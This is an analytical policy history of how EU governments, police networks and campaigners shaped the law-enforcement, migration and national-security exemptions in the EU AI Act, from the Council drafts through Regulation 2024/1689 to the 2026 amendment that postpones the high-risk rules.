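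National police experts also discussed the Act, less visibly, through the European Clearing Board, an informal network set up in 2020 on Germany's initiative so that police forces could steer the work of Europol's Innovation Lab. Statewatch's *Building the infrastructure*, a chapter of its 2025 report, draws on the agendas of the Board's Strategic Group on AI. The group met at least 19 times between the Commission's proposal and the Act's adoption, and discussed the Act at all but one of those meetings. In March 2022 it was writing a two-page statement of the police position and noted that a Council meeting would deal with the police articles. In April it heard how that meeting had gone, and in July it discussed a document for the Council's telecoms working party.

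In a planning paper of February 2023, staff of the EU Innovation Hub for Internal Security, which Europol's Innovation Lab hosts, credited the group with having "triggered important changes in the Council position on the AI Act". They listed changes concerning the definition of AI, the classification of systems, remote biometrics, fingerprints, and the publication of systems that police use or develop. The staff were hardly neutral, since they were judging their colleagues' success and the Hub had been asking for more money and staff.

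The agendas prove that the group tried to influence the Council, but not that it succeeded. Several of the changes it claimed credit for had other supporters. Portugal had questioned the ban and the high-risk list in May 2021, and a number of governments thought the definition of AI was too broad. The group's members also worked for national police forces, which could make the same points to their own ministries, so it is hard for an outsider to separate the group's influence from that of the governments. Statewatch concedes in the chapter that it cannot verify the group's claim from the documents. But in the summary of the same report, Jones and Lanneau state as fact that police lobbying helped cause the Act's loopholes.

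AlgorithmWatch cites a report by the news service Tagesspiegel Background that Germany had asked for looser requirements in policing, migration, asylum and border control. Soon afterwards, a Council draft of 19 October exempted these areas from transparency rules. Anonymous sources in the German government and parliament told AlgorithmWatch that this demand, and another to soften the limits on biometric identification, came from the interior ministry under Nancy Faeser. The sources were well placed to know where their government's position came from. AlgorithmWatch saw both demands as a breach of the governing parties' coalition agreement. It is less certain that Germany's request caused the October change, because France and Czechia had already been moving in that direction.

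Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann obtained minutes of Coreper meetings for the journalism group Investigate Europe. Their article *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (2025) reports that France's representative told the other ambassadors on 18 November 2022 that "the exclusion of security and defence" had to be "maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, Czechia, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria backed France at a later meeting.

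The journalists present this as France seeking to extend to all authorities a freedom the law would have given only to the military. The minutes show how much the exclusion mattered to France, but the word "maintained" implies that France was defending something already in the text. The Council's drafts had excluded national security since Slovenia's draft a year earlier, and by May 2022 France had reported that other governments "broadly welcomed" the exclusion.

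## 2023 to 2026: the final negotiations, the adopted law and its amendment

Sweden, which held the Presidency in the first half of 2023, predicted in a discussion paper of 17 February that the Parliament's position would "diverge significantly" from the Council's, notably on police use of live biometric identification. It wanted governments to coordinate their ministries so that "internal security sector considerations" reached the working parties negotiating the AI Act and several other digital laws. COSI, the committee of interior officials, was to keep monitoring those laws and help create "a positive narrative" about what police need from technology.

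Statewatch's headline for the paper, in *Exceptions, loopholes and carve-outs*, was harsher than the paper itself. In the passages Statewatch quoted, Sweden did not ask for any particular exemption, and any government has to reconcile its ministries' positions before it negotiates.

Statewatch does not appear to have published any further Council drafts of the Act in 2023 or 2024, but other outlets obtained documents from the negotiations. Luca Bertuzzi, who covered the talks for Euractiv, posted the near-final text in January 2024. The German news site netzpolitik.org published the Council's demands for the last round, and Investigate Europe later obtained minutes of the ambassadors' meetings.

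### The Parliament's bans and Spain's package

The Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023. It wanted to ban live biometric identification in public places for everyone, with no exceptions, which would have answered Portugal's old complaint about shopping centres by banning their cameras too. Police could search recorded footage only with a court's permission and in connection with a serious crime. The Parliament also voted to ban:

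- software that predicts whether a person will offend;
- emotion recognition by police, border guards, employers and schools;
- biometric systems that sort people by protected traits such as ethnicity or religion;
- face databases built by indiscriminate copying of images from the internet or CCTV.

Spain chaired the Council from July and had to find a deal with the Parliament. In a note to ambassadors dated 17 October, it proposed a trade. The Council would accept tighter limits on live identification than the Commission had proposed in 2021, allowing it for half as many types of offence. In return, the Parliament would drop or narrow most of its bans and accept all but two of the Council's exceptions for police.

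Spain suggested two options for the exemption from the public database. Police and border authorities could enter limited information in the public part, or they could register in a closed part. For the first option, Spain pointed to a Washington State law that makes public agencies publish accountability reports. Spain also wanted to keep the exemption for the EU's large migration and police databases but end it on a fixed date. The Parliament had asked for full compliance within four years of the law's entry into force.

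Slovenia had removed crime analytics from the high-risk list two years earlier without giving a reason. Spain now argued that such tools affect fundamental rights less than predictive policing and profiling do. That may be true of a tool that finds patterns in burglaries, but less so of one that links named people and is used to give their names to an investigator. Spain's criticism of the Parliament's rule on recorded footage was stronger, because the treaty article that the Parliament had used to define serious crime includes corruption but not murder.

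The negotiators met on 24 October but reached no agreement on the bans or the police exceptions, as the Council of the EU later told ambassadors.

### What the ambassadors argued

The minutes obtained by Maggiore and colleagues record some of the governments' reasons. Spain's ambassador told Coreper in October that predictive policing was "an important tool for the effective work of law enforcement", nearly the wording of Spain's own note. Spain was chair but had its own interest in the matter, since its police already used such software. Ireland, Czechia and Finland opposed a complete ban in November.

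Denmark argued on 29 November that a ban on emotion recognition had to be proportionate and should apply only where there was a risk of discrimination. The Netherlands, Portugal and Slovakia also disliked extending bans to the police. Greece demanded that any ban on live identification explicitly exclude prisons and border zones. The Council had already taken this position in its general approach, which did not treat either as a public space, as heise online's *AI Regulation* had reported.

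France gave the most specific argument. It wrote on 24 November that police must be able to search for someone "expressing a religious belief or political opinion", for instance by wearing a badge, if that person was involved in violent extremism or posed a terrorist risk. But a badge is not a biometric feature, so a ban on biometric sorting probably would not have prevented the search. France also warned that companies might move to regions "where fundamental rights did not play a role".

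Campaigners, by contrast, wanted stricter rules. In July, a statement in Statewatch's *EU civil society calls for rights to be prioritised* urged negotiators to reject the national-security exemption. The September appeal in Statewatch's *Police AI needs strict limits and controls, warn civil society organisations* added that police, migration and security agencies should have the same duty as others to register high-risk systems. On 29 November, EDRi's *Civil society statement* (2023), from 16 organisations, asked the Council for a full ban on remote biometric identification in public.

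### The last round

The final trilogue opened on 6 December 2023. ECNL, a legal group that works with civil society organisations, said in its statement *EU reaches agreement on the Artificial Intelligence Act* that the talks lasted more than 36 hours, the first 22 without a break. It complained that Spain had pressed the Parliament, after a sleepless night, to accept concessions on policing and national security that nobody had discussed in preparatory meetings. An official who was there told Maggiore and colleagues that negotiators did not reach the bans until six in the morning.

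On 8 December 2023, while talks continued, EuroMed Rights' *Open letter to EU AI Act negotiators* accused governments of pushing to allow "most forms of predictive policing". The Council's list of demands, published in full in Henning's *Die Wunschliste der Mitgliedstaaten* for netzpolitik.org, supports this accusation. The Council would have banned police only from opening a criminal investigation into someone solely because of a prediction, without reasonable suspicion or meaningful human assessment.

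The adopted law is stricter than that list on some points and looser on others. The Council wanted 19 types of offence to justify live identification, but the law has 16, leaving out computer crime, arson and trafficking in cultural goods. The law gives police 24 hours to request authorisation in urgent cases, rather than the 48 the Council wanted. For searches of recorded footage, the Council offered only a duty to notify supervisors. Article 26 requires permission from a court or an administrative authority when police search for a particular suspect or convict, though not for the first identification of a suspect.

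On other points the law is looser than the Council's own list. The Council had written that only a judge could authorise live identification, but the law also lets an independent administrative authority do so. The law also allows searches for missing persons, whom the list left out. The list excluded military and defence uses outright, but on national security it only preserved governments' powers. The law excludes military, defence and national-security uses, which fits ECNL's account of late concessions.

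The Parliament approved the law on 13 March 2024, and it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July as Regulation 2024/1689. The table traces the disputed clauses from the proposal to the published text.

| Clause | Commission proposal, April 2021 | Paper Statewatch published | General approach, December 2022 | Regulation 2024/1689 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live biometric identification by police | Ban, except for crime victims, imminent threats to life or safety, terrorism, and suspects in 32 types of offence | Slovenia, November 2021: drops "imminent"; adds health, critical infrastructure and convicts | Keeps the wider threats; adds people who refuse or are unable to identify themselves | Article 5: ban, except for victims of three kinds of crime, missing persons, imminent threats, terrorism, and suspects in 16 types of offence |
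| Public database | Providers register all listed high-risk systems | France, April 2022: police, migration and asylum systems stay in, without their context of use | Police and border authorities, and their providers, are exempt | Article 49: they register less information, in a non-public section |
| Sensitive operational data | No such term | Czechia, September 2022: takes this data out of six duties | Keeps the protection | Article 3 defines the term; several duties still exclude the data |
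| Crime analytics | High-risk | Slovenia, November 2021: not high-risk | Not high-risk | Annex III: not on the high-risk list |
| Large migration and police databases | AI components exempt if in service within a year of the Act's application, unless later laws significantly change them | Commission slides, May 2021: avoid delaying the databases | Keeps the exemption | Article 111: components in service before 2 August 2027 must comply by 31 December 2030 |
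| National security | Excludes only military uses | Slovenia, November 2021: excludes systems "exclusively" for military or national-security purposes | Excludes military, defence and national security | Article 2: excludes systems "exclusively" for those three purposes |

The Parliament gained most on live identification, where the law is stricter than the Commission's proposal. It also got the open-ended exemption for the large databases replaced with a deadline for compliance. The ban on predictive policing is broader than the Council's last offer. Police may not use a system to estimate the risk that someone will offend based solely on profiling or personality traits, though they may use one to support a human assessment already relying on objective facts linked to a crime.

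The Parliament won less on the database. Police and migration systems are back in it, but only the Commission, national supervisors and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, can see their entries. A supervisor can therefore learn from the database that a border agency has bought a risk-scoring tool and question the agency about it, but a journalist or a rejected visa applicant can't. The entries also omit what data a system uses and how it works. Spain's other option, a short public entry, would have protected investigations nearly as well while giving the public some information.

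Negotiators also rewrote the Council's exemption for systems whose output was "purely accessory". A provider can now classify a listed system as not high-risk if, for example, it performs a narrow procedural task, but never if it profiles people. This change deals with much of Estonia's objection, but it leaves providers to judge their own products. In a working document obtained by Maggiore and colleagues, the Parliament's legal service criticised the "high level of subjectivity left to companies".

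### How wide the exemptions are

In their 2025 report for Statewatch, Jones and Lanneau conclude that the Act subjects police and border AI to "extremely limited accountability, oversight and transparency measures". They are largely right about transparency. Besides the closed register, the law keeps France's exception, under which police do not always have to disclose their use of emotion recognition, and Czechia's exception, which allows unfinished systems to be tested on people without their consent.

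One justification for such tests is that nobody can ask a whole crowd for consent before trying out a camera, though Jones and Lanneau see "no reasonable justification" for them. The safeguards matter more, and Spain strengthened them to win the Parliament's agreement. A supervisor must approve the test plan, a test may last six months before any extension, and it must not harm the people involved. But the public will probably never hear of most tests, because providers register them in the closed part of the database.

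Their complaint about "sensitive operational data" is too broad. They are right that the law does not settle who decides what counts, but the definition covers only data about criminal offences, and only if disclosing that data could jeopardise criminal proceedings. An asylum office could not easily use it to shield an ordinary asylum file, even though some of the clauses mention asylum authorities.

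They also write that people outside the EU, such as visa applicants, have none of the Act's protections. Someone applying from Lagos cannot use the Act to demand an explanation of a decision, but whoever supplies or uses the system must still meet the duties on testing, data quality and human oversight, wherever the applicant lives.

Jones and Lanneau write that the Act would not apply if police used a system for national-security purposes. Maggiore and colleagues go further and suggest that police could now "freely" target climate protests with AI surveillance. Both leave out the word "exclusively", which limits the exemption. According to the law's recitals, the Act covers a system used for both national security and policing, as well as one built for an intelligence service and later used by police. This closes the gap in Slovenia's 2021 draft. The main danger is that a government could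 assign a system solely to national security, because the Act contains no test of whether that designation is true.

Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a legal researcher at the University of Amsterdam, argues that the EU's Court of Justice would limit the AI Act's national-security exclusion. She told Maggiore and colleagues that the court's 2020 and 2022 rulings on telecoms data held that private companies remain subject to EU law when they help with national security, and that governments must justify relying on the exception. The argument is persuasive for companies that work for security services, but the AI Act's exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity", words the telecoms law did not contain. Judges could still refuse to accept an unsupported claim of national security, but they would have to interpret the clause contrary to its apparent purpose.

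The Act prohibits biometric systems that infer race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, but adds that the ban does not cover categorising biometric data "in the area of law enforcement". Jones and Lanneau take this to exclude the police from the ban. They also report the view of the EDPS, which warns against treating the sentence as "a general derogation" and reads it as confirming that other kinds of categorisation have legitimate purposes. The EDPS's reading is better, because the Council had asked in December for permission to categorise people by these traits when they were linked to a specific crime, and the adopted text contains no such permission.

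The Act's text on emotion recognition does not allow a narrower reading. It bans the practice only at work and in education. Amnesty International's *EU AI Act Trilogues* had called this limit "bizarre" when it appeared in leaked Council papers. The EDPS pointed out that the reason for the ban, the imbalance of power between the parties, applies even more strongly to the police.

Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital-rights lawyer, expects the exceptions to have little effect in practice. He told Maggiore and colleagues that an exception in the Act does not make something lawful, because national constitutions still protect fundamental rights. The clause on live identification supports his view, since police may use its exceptions only where a national law authorises them. If a parliament passes no such law, the ban stays intact. Data protection law also applies to policing, and the EDPS has said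 that governments must consider whether they could achieve the same purpose without biometric data.

Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches the law and ethics of AI in Brussels, doubts that this is very reassuring. She said that oversight usually begins after the violation and that the people affected are often the least able to complain. Her objection is hard to answer when the use is secret, because people can't invoke a constitution against a system they don't know about.

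### The 2026 amendment

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a law postponing them entered into force six days earlier. According to itcko's *EU AI Omnibus*, a guide for IT teams, the Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement on 7 May. The Parliament adopted the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the AI Omnibus, postpones the rules for high-risk uses in policing, migration and the courts to 2 December 2027. The legislators gave the general reason that technical standards and national supervisors were not ready.

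The delay changes some of the dates in Statewatch's 2025 report.

| Rule | Date in Statewatch's 2025 report | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Older high-risk systems escape the rules unless their design changes significantly | In use or on sale before 2 August 2026 | In use or on sale before 2 December 2027 |
| Older systems for public authorities must comply anyway | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged |
| AI in the large migration and police databases must comply | 31 December 2030, if in service before 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |

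The new cut-off gives police suppliers 16 more months. Once a company has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the cut-off, it can keep selling that model as long as the design doesn't change. A police force could therefore buy a facial recognition system in 2029 that meets none of the high-risk requirements, if the model first went on sale in November 2027. The supplier and the force would have until August 2030 to comply.

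Jones and Lanneau's summary describes the large databases as having "a total exemption from the law until 2030". This overstated the exemption even in 2025, because the Act's bans already applied to those databases.

The amendment leaves the closed register for police and migration systems as it was. The register will probably stay nearly empty until December 2027, because the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply before then. The amendment does shorten the entry for a listed system that its provider has classified as not high-risk. The Commission had proposed abolishing these entries. The Parliament and the Council kept them, but providers no longer have to summarise their grounds or name the countries where the system is available. Police and migration entries never included the grounds, so for these systems supervisors lose only the list of countries.

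The Omnibus also bans AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026. It too has an exception for the police, who may generate abuse material for an investigation where national law allows it.

Under the Act, equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can still obtain documents about high-risk systems, but they must now request them through the supervisor responsible for the system. For police and migration systems, that is normally the data protection authority. Jones and Lanneau describe data protection authorities as underfunded. The European Union told supervisors to reply "without undue delay" but set no deadline.
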